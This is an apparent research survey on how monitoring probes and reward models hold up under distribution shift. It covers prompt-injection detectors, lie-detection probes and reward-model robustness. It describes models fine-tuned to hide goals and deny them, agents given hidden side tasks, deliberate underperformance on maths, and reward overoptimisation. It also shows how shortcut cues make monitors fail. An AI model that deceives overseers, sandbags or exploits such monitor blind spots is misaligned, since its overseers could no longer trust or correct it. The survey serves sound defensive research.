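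Testing a probe on sources left out of its training data cannot reveal a shortcut that all the sources share. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which AI agents use banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Probes for injections usually learn to separate the moment after an agent reads injected text from other moments in the same attacked conversation. Those moments also differ in their position and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, instead of activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from its training data.

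Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on the same moments with the injection removed. In new applications, standard probes flagged a median of 70% of these harmless cases across six models. Adding such cases to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an injection, cut this to 6%. At the default threshold, the retrained probes also flagged fewer attacks written as plain text (58%, down from 95%), but they ranked those attacks above the harmless cases more reliably than the standard probes did. An operator would therefore need to reset the threshold using normal traffic from the new application.

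### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Language models can recognise harm when asked, so a probe might do better if it read the model's activations after such a question. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model writes its real response.

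David and Fomin ran the leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks. To compute an AUROC for each of the nine, they ranked its attacks against the same pool of benign prompts. The scores still come from separately trained probes, so they advise comparing changes in AUROC rather than absolute levels. The table shows the average change from adding each instruction, in percentage points. Recall is the share of attacks caught at a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts.

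| Added instruction | Llama AUROC | Llama recall | Qwen AUROC | Qwen recall | Gemma AUROC | Gemma recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +1.2 | +4.2 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Meaningless labels raised AUROC about as much as real ones, so most of the gain seems to come simply from asking for a classification. Real labels improved recall much more than meaningless ones on Llama and somewhat more on Gemma. Recall is probably the more useful measure, because a monitor for rare attacks needs few false alarms. It rose from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 30% to 35% on Qwen and from 18% to 42% on Gemma, so about half of the attacks or more still go undetected. On Qwen, however, recall on Mosscap fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

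*Latent Undertow*, Fomin's original study and this one all come from the same company, Zenity, and share many datasets, so a replication on other data would be valuable.

### Long prompts and uncertain cases in Gemini

Developers sometimes know in advance how a probe's inputs will differ from its training data. Kramár and colleagues expected attackers to hide cyberattack requests in very long prompts, but they had trained most of their probes only on short ones. Many probes average a score over all the tokens, so a short attack in a long prompt barely changes the result. If 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is still about −1.

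Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but a long benign prompt has many more chances to contain a misleading token. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
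| Highest token score (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token window (preferred) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the preferred design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers chose the preferred probe after comparing results on the test data, so its figures may be slightly too favorable, but that could not explain a fall from 88% to 3%. Under other shifts, the new design still missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

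For harder cases, Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. With a probe score p and two thresholds, the rule is:

- if p ≤ t₀, allow the prompt
- if t₀ < p < t₁, ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide
- if p ≥ t₁, flag the prompt

Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports a combination that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings.

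This arrangement helps only if the inputs the probe would misclassify score between the two thresholds. A probe that averages over a million tokens may score a hidden attack below the lower threshold, and the system would then not send it to Flash. Before relying on such a system, an operator should check what share of the probe's mistakes on shifted data falls between the thresholds.

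## Testing lie-detection probes against misleading cues

A lie-detection probe is meant to detect from a language model's activations whether the model believes what it is saying. The leave-one-dataset-out test misses shortcuts that all the datasets share. Lie-detection datasets may well share one, because researchers often get a model to lie by instructing it to. A probe trained on these lies could learn to detect the instruction, and it would do well on any new dataset whose lies also follow instructions.

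### When the cue and the truth agree

A simple model shows how much this can hide. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Let c be +1 or −1 for a cue, such as an instruction to be honest or to lie. Suppose the probe gives the cue three times as much weight as the truth:

score = 0.3t + 0.9c + noise

If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC depends on how the test data combine t and c:

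| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The cue always agrees with the truth | 0.96 |
| The cue is unrelated to the truth | 0.62 |
| The cue always contradicts the truth | 0.20 |

The probe scores 0.96 on a new dataset of the first kind, no matter how unfamiliar the topics are. Reversing the cue exposes the problem most clearly. If the AUROC on reversed data is below 0.5, the cue influences the probe more than the truth does. The probe may still use the cue when the AUROC is above 0.5, but the truth has more influence.

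To build a reversed test, a researcher looks for a cue that goes with the truth in the fitting data, then writes pairs of answers in which only the false answer has the cue. The researcher should measure the cue to confirm that it is reversed. It also helps to score the same answers with the cue in the true one instead, because a low score on the reversed test alone might only mean that the probe works poorly on unusual text.

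### Lies told in character

Role-play is a natural place to look for misleading cues, because a model can confidently state falsehoods that its character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement made in role-play as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and says the government faked the Moon landing is lying. Some people would call this acting, but the researchers chose the definition because users receive the same false information either way.

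The study used 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a citizen of Star Trek's Federation and a medieval physician. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an assistant. One of the researchers checked all 8,916 responses by hand.

In these data, every false reply follows a character prompt and every true reply follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore created a shared-prompt condition, which puts both replies after the character prompt. For example, a statement that the Moon landing was real might follow the conspiracy theorist's prompt. The prompt then no longer distinguishes true replies from false ones, and two other cues are reversed, because the false reply is now the one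 that obeys the prompt and the one the model is more likely to write.

Three further tests each reverse a single cue:

- Likelihood: models usually give true answers a higher probability than false ones. In the original data, the true reply was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. The test shows the model a quiz that awards points for false answers, with mostly false answers in the earlier rounds. The false answer to the next question was then the more probable one in all 100 pairs.
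- Persona belief: a prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
- Compliance: a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and breaks the rule, while a false answer follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the type of bracket gives nothing away.

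Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama, with results for the role-play replies in the first three columns and for the reversed cues in the last three.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Shared assistant prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
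|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar instructions, different fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
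| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

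The probe in the third row, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025, was trained on identical true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the two classes differed only in the instruction. Its AUROC falls from 0.862 with separate prompts to 0.438 with a shared character prompt. It can't rely only on recognising the prompt, because it scores 0.819 when both replies follow the assistant prompt. It seems to also use some feature of the replies whose relationship to lying changes direction with the prompt. Its low scores on the likelihood and compliance tests (0.399 and 0.170) suggest that this feature may be likelihood or compliance.

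The "did you lie?" probe comes from *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). They asked models which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The probe reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Under the shared character prompt, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rates the true reply as more deceptive than the false one.

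The same probe scores an AUROC of 0.991 under the shared assistant prompt. The replies are identical in both shared-prompt conditions, so changing the system prompt is enough to lower the AUROC to 0.328. In the simple model above, a probe with these two scores would weight the cues about 1.5 times as heavily as the truth.

It is less clear which cues are responsible. On Llama, this probe fails only the compliance test. On Gemma 4, it passes all three tests with scores of at least 0.990, yet it scores 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other misleading cues they have not identified.

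The compliance test also predicts little about the other probes. Across the nine rows for earlier probes, the rank correlation between the compliance score and the score under the shared character prompt is −0.18. The probe with the lowest compliance score (0.032) has the highest score of any earlier probe under that prompt (0.901). Following a rule about brackets may be too different from following an instruction to play a character for one to predict the other.

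The researchers trained their own probe on true and false statements and on questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, for example by telling the model always to say no. The correct answer to such a question goes against the instruction and is improbable. Perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests therefore mostly confirm that the training stopped the probe from relying on those two cues, as intended.

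The role-play result is stronger evidence, because the training data covered only city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, with no characters. Under the shared character prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. A nearly identical probe without the extra questions scored 0.885, 0.668 and 0.215. However, the result is not fully independent of the training design, because the shared character prompt reverses the same two cues. Some individual results were also weaker than these averages, such as 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

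The researchers inserted the reply in which a conspiracy theorist character defends the Moon landing, and a monitor would rarely see one like it. An operator who only wants to know whether a model has slipped into a harmful character may find the scores with separate prompts more relevant. But characters also say true things, and a probe that rates their true statements as more deceptive than their false ones can't help a reader find the falsehoods in a conversation.

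### One probe for every kind of lie

Different kinds of lie may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions used to train probes like the one in the third row. One pair of prompts contrasted openness with concealment, and another real sources with invented ones. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

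They then compared three ways of choosing a probe on ten deception datasets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| One universal probe | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The researchers used 50 examples from each of three datasets to choose the universal probe, and excluded those examples from the final score. An operator could choose a probe the same way, so 0.032 is a realistic estimate of the gain, at least for datasets like these.

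The gain of 0.108 comes from running all the type-specific probes on each dataset and reporting the best score. An operator who meets a new kind of lie has no labels for identifying the best probe. Reporting the best of many scores also inflates the figure through luck. The smallest dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07. The 0.108 is therefore the most that even a perfect choice among these probes could have gained on these examples.

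Probes can score higher than this. Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine cases out of ten, though they may have learned cues specific to that dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks on whether choosing by type could work in practice. In one, they split each dataset in half and picked the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. This means many of the differences between probes are real. But the method still needs labelled examples of the lie in question. The paper reports the chosen probe's rank on the second half but not its AUROC there, which would have been a fair replacement for the 0.797.

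In the other check, they generated 16 artificial datasets, each showing one known type of deception. The probe for that type beat the standard probe on 12 datasets and ranked among the top three on 8 (about 3 would be expected by chance). They take this as evidence that an operator who knew the type of deception in advance could reach the ceiling. That seems too strong, because half of the matching probes missed the top three even on data made to show their type of deception.

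One of the ten datasets appears to contain an accidental reversal. It puts the model under pressure to lie about facts it knows, often by giving it a role. The standard probe scored 0.374 on this dataset, worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, and the probe flags the reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This explanation fits the failures on the compliance test.

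Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also distinguish between an upper bound and a usable method. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on reports in which a model conceals insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. Using labels from the test data, they found about 15 directions in the training activations that carried over well. A probe restricted to such directions reached 0.929, which they call an upper bound.

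Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose the directions by reading training examples, without any test labels, and this probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. On a dataset where models deliberately underperform, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, far below the upper bound of 0.832. They found that the original probe relied heavily on directions that seemed to encode surface features of the training scenarios.

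### A larger training set that separates the cues

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results from training on far more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or in the kind of interaction. About three-quarters of the transcripts start from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The dataset includes replies of "yes" and "no" to such questions after both true and false answers. "Yes" is a lie after a false answer but honest after a true one, so neither the word nor the earlier answer alone predicts the label. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

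The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that used software tools in two simulated environments. Some agents had only an ordinary task, and others also had instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each step, the researchers added a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' visible messages and actions. Most of the probes' training data are simple, artificial conversations, so these results show strong transfer.

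According to the paper's appendices, the researchers chose the probes' learning rate, optimizer and similar hyperparameters using 5,000 held-out FIBS transcripts, not the agent transcripts. None of the held-out transcripts shared a source prompt with the training data. The researchers used the same settings for every model.

The researchers did, however, compare three follow-up questions on the test transcripts. In one environment they used a general question, which asks whether the agent did anything the user didn't ask for, even though a more specific one usually scored higher. In the other they used the specific question, which asks about a hidden side task, because the general one gave too many false positives. That makes the 0.980 partly a step 2 score on the five-step scale.

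Whether the probe beats the text monitor on this measure probably depends on which question is used. The best probe's 0.980 is for the agent Qwen3.5-397B, where the specific question raised each probe's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. With the general question, the best probe would probably have fallen below the monitor's 0.976. An operator also may not know to ask about a hidden side task. On another agent, Kimi K3, the two strongest probe designs scored at least 0.97 with all three questions, but a simpler linear design gained about 0.12 from the specific question.

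The system prompt may also be a cue here, since only agents with a hidden task had a prompt describing one. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly control for this by counting the steps before an agent starts on its hidden task as innocent. A stricter test would compare steps before and after that point using only the agents with hidden tasks. Even then, a probe might detect that the later steps follow longer transcripts.

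A multiple-choice test controls the cues better. The researchers selected questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a supposed answer key that either agreed or disagreed with the model's answer. They kept only replies that followed the key without mentioning it. Honest and dishonest replies therefore both follow the key, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting whether a reply follows it.

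The researchers also set the threshold for this test in advance, using honest FIBS transcripts. On seven of nine models, their largest probe flagged 53% to 97% of the dishonest replies and at most 7% of the honest ones. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it flagged far too many honest replies.

### Two studies of hidden goals

The results conflict most for models trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as assuming the user is a woman, and to deny it. They kept only denials where the model acknowledged the behaviour in its written reasoning. They also tuned the probes on a separate set of prompted lies, so the results below do not benefit from tuning on the test data.

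| Detector | Median AUROC, prompted lies | Median AUROC, hidden behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Median balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, was 0.50 to 0.65 on the hidden behaviours. Poor thresholds explain part of this. The probe trained on instructions ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the lies using what the reasoning revealed.

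Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe's threshold. The released code used the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each response. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, but with the error corrected it caught 73.2%.

Fine-tuning seems to have caused much of the "did you lie?" probe's decline. When Cooney and colleagues put the belief about the user's gender in the system prompt instead of training it into the model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93.

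Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these fine-tuned models and one of their own. They compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of the other models' goals, so the lies and the honest answers were all denials. The median AUROC was 0.91. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe detected a median of 40% of the lies.

Their own model provides an unusually direct test. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but treats free users normally, and one line of the system prompt specifies the customer type. When the model denies having this goal, it is lying to enterprise customers but being honest with free users. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users it scored 0.745, whereas an ideal lie detector would score 0.5 because all the answers are honest. The probe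 therefore still responded somewhat to the subject of the denial. But at the same threshold, it flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and only 2% of the free-user ones.

The probes added little to what could be learned by questioning the models. The researchers also scored each denial by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probability of "no" with that of "yes". This method needs no probe, and its median AUROC was also 0.91.

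The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.63, for a model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English. The researchers suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. Adding an example of the behaviour to the previous turn raised the AUROC to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But even without the example, the model's own yes-or-no probabilities reached 0.72 and a more compute-intensive method of reading activations reached 0.80, so the probe seems to have missed some of the available information.

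On the seven shared models, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare a median AUROC of 0.94 for their probe with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own answers about cities | 163,016 varied transcripts |
| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token of the last exchange |
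| Text the probe reads | The answer to "did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Honest comparison | Control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other models' goals |
| Base models | Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the larger probe design accounts for between half and all of the difference. When they trained linear probes on single layers with the FIBS data, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. They have not separated the effects of the training data, the questions and the honest comparison answers.

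Visible reasoning could also have helped their probe. The 0.94 was measured with the model's reasoning still in its context, and both teams had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal. The probe might therefore have detected a contradiction between the reasoning and the reply. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the median for the same seven models was 0.90, so visible reasoning probably explains only a small part of the gap.

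Running both probes on the same denials would show how much the newer one improves on the older. Another useful test would be to run a FIBS-trained probe on role-play with a shared character prompt, where the "did you lie?" probe fell to 0.328. Both datasets are public, so the main work would be training a FIBS probe for Llama 3.3 or one of the Gemma models.

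## Testing reward models beyond their preference data

Developers usually train a reward model on most of a preference dataset and report its pairwise accuracy on the rest. The held-out pairs share their prompt sources, response writers and annotators with the training pairs. In use, the reward model may score responses to new kinds of prompt or from new writers. It may also score responses that someone selected, or trained a language model to produce, because they earn high rewards. Benchmarks can test a reward model on new prompts and new writers fairly easily. Testing it on optimised responses is harder because they don't exist until the optimisation has begun.

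### The training loss and the held-out score

For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training gives a large weight to any cue that reliably separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not the cue is related to quality.

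*RM-R1* (2025) describes such a cue in the Skywork preference data, a widely used collection of about 80,000 pairs. In roughly 30% of the pairs, mostly maths and code, only the rejected response contains a stray formatting token. A reward model that detected this token and guessed at random on the other pairs would be right on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of them overall. A random held-out slice contains the token too, so testing on it can't expose the problem.

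Label noise limits the held-out score in a different way. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's own, then a model with true accuracy a will score

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with 80% scores 68%. Label noise therefore lowers the highest achievable score and shrinks the differences between models.

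We can roughly estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on InstructGPT's preference data from the 73% agreement between its labelers. If each label were independently wrong with the same probability, 73% agreement would imply that 16% of labels were wrong. A model that always identified the better response would then match a single labeler 84% of the time. But some disagreements are differences of taste, and a reward model with a single output cannot match both labelers' preferences.

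A reward model can be useful even if it scores low on noisy labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew training labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them favoured the worse response. Even a perfect model would match only 66.4% of such labels. Reward models trained on them still became better at picking good responses as the number of comparisons grew.

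Using labels that annotators agree on more can narrow what a test covers. *SoliReward* had five annotators judge video clips either singly (pass or fail) or in pairs. Agreement was higher for single clips, with a kappa of 0.49 against 0.35, so each training pair was made by matching a clip that passed with one that failed. Accuracy on such pairs doesn't show how well the reward model chooses between two clips that both pass, which matters once a video generator passes most of the time.

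### New prompts

Testing a reward model on new prompts requires prompts that don't overlap with its training data. In 2024, the RewardBench team told Skywork's developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the developers then found 673 RewardBench prompts that shared a run of more than seven words with their data. After they removed the affected pairs, all of which came from a synthetic source called Magpie Ultra, 460 matches remained. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so about 15% of them still had a match.

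A match of this length is weak evidence of copying, because many coding prompts open with the same phrases. The count also misses reworded copies.

When the developers retrained their reward models on the cleaned data, the scores went up, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the original scores much. Seeing a prompt in training helps a model little unless the training data also show which kind of response wins. The deletions may even have helped, because Magpie Ultra is also the source of the stray token. On RewardBench 2, which uses newer prompts, Malik and colleagues list the original 27-billion-parameter model at 75.8% and the retrained one at 75.3%, a difference well within sampling error.

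RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. About 70% are real user queries that had not been released before. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap, so the benchmark is more independent of the tests developers later run on their language models.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of new prompts alone, because the format also changed. The second version mostly asks for the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which could explain much of the drop. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four 73% of the time, a fall of 17 points even if the pairs were no harder. In practice, errors on the same item tend to occur together, so the format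 probably accounts for less than 17 points.

Comparing scores across models is more informative. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either benchmark, and the two benchmark scores correlated more strongly for these models than for other developers' models. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models towards the first benchmark. The correlation was 0.97 among 17 of Malik and colleagues' models, but three of these were deliberately bad, which raised the figure.

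A single benchmark can also exaggerate the difference between two training sets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models trained on various public datasets. The one trained on a Magpie dataset scored 87.7% on RewardBench, and the one trained on the Tulu 2.5 data scored 76.7%. But their averages over seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, were 67.0% and 67.1%. The Tulu 2.5 model did better on four of the other six.

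### New wording and new writers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos and putting spaces around punctuation. They applied most changes to both responses, so the better response should still score higher.

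Formatting distinguishes the correct response from the incorrect one in every RewardBench maths item. The correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. One of Wu and colleagues' changes swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. They also tested seven leading reward models of the usual kind, and the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

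To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase ỹ differently:

penalty = α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
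|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model beat the model with the penalty in every category on the original items but lost to it in three of the four on the altered ones. The model with the penalty was also better at choosing among 64 responses, as judged by the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases used in training, so its judgments may have been biased towards the model with the penalty.

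Some of these drops matter less than others because the alterations behind them are unlikely in normal use, such as encoding the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher or labelling every line of correct code "bad". The standard model dropped by 4.9 to 11.8 points under paraphrasing alone, which is probably a better guide to the effect of ordinary changes in wording.

The type of reward model also matters. An explicit reward model adds a small linear layer to a language model and reads the reward from the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, h(x, y). An implicit one has no extra layer. Its reward is

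r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability that the trained language model assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability before training and β is a constant. Any language model trained directly on preferences can serve as an implicit reward model.

Razin and colleagues explain why the implicit kind copes worse with rewording. After a training step on one pair, an explicit model's reward for a new response changes in proportion to

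h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response also gains reward. An implicit model instead raises the probability of the chosen response's specific words. Probabilities must sum to one, so alternative words become less likely, and a paraphrase that uses them can lose reward. The derivation assumes the representations stay fixed, but the experiments trained the whole model.

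In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. The explicit models were also perfectly accurate on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so training had reversed the implicit models' preferences on the new wordings.

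Their larger experiments complicate the picture:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

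Implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones when the wording changes, but the chat-trained ones did better on maths and code, so implicit models do not generalise worse in every case. The maths results are hard to interpret because both sets of experiments used RewardBench's maths items, where the answer format gives away the correct response. Both maths-trained models scored close to chance on chat and code, despite scoring 97% on test data from the same distribution as their training data.

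Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit models were correct on 99.3% of the test cases but couldn't produce a single correct route, so recognising a correct answer evidently doesn't depend on being able to write one.

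Reward models may also favour responses from the language model they were built on. When Malik and colleagues compared rankings of responses from eight language models, each family of reward models ranked responses from its own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A test with responses from only one language model would miss this bias.

### When the shifted test is easier

SoliReward's accuracy on physical plausibility and deformed subjects was 80.08% on clips from new generators and 78.48% on held-out data, possibly because the new clips were easier. Four of the seven outside reward models in the comparison also scored higher on the new clips, one by 17 points, while three scored lower. The seven gained 3.3 points on average, twice SoliReward's 1.6, so the change of generators may have slightly lowered SoliReward's accuracy, an effect offset by the easier clips. The outside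 models' results vary too much to measure that effect.

SoliReward's accuracy in judging how well a clip matches its prompt fell from 79.02% on the first set to 60.25% on the second, while the accuracy of the four outside models with usable continuous scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.7 points. The second set was apparently no harder for them, so most of SoliReward's 19-point drop probably comes from the change of source. As in the VR-Thinker case, the same annotation process supplied the labels for both sets, so neither result measures accuracy against labels from annotators with different standards.

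### Responses optimised for reward

Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary responses perfectly, but one in every 100 responses contains something, such as a confident but invented citation, that makes the model reward it more than any ordinary response, although it is much worse. The model misranks any pair with exactly one such response. About 2% of random pairs are like this, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%.

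Now suppose a developer samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n sampling. The chance of keeping a bad response is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the quality of ordinary responses follows a standard normal distribution and that the bad ones have a quality of −3.

| Responses sampled | Chance of keeping a bad one | Average true quality |
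|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | −3.00 |

Choosing a response by reward helps at first but then does more harm than picking one at random. The reward model and its 98% accuracy are the same in every row.

A random test will probably miss rarer weaknesses. If one response in 10,000 exposes a weakness, a test of 1,000 response pairs has an 18% chance of including such a response. Reinforcement learning can still find the weakness, because it makes any response that earns an unusually high reward more likely in the next round.

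In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxies on 90% of them. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

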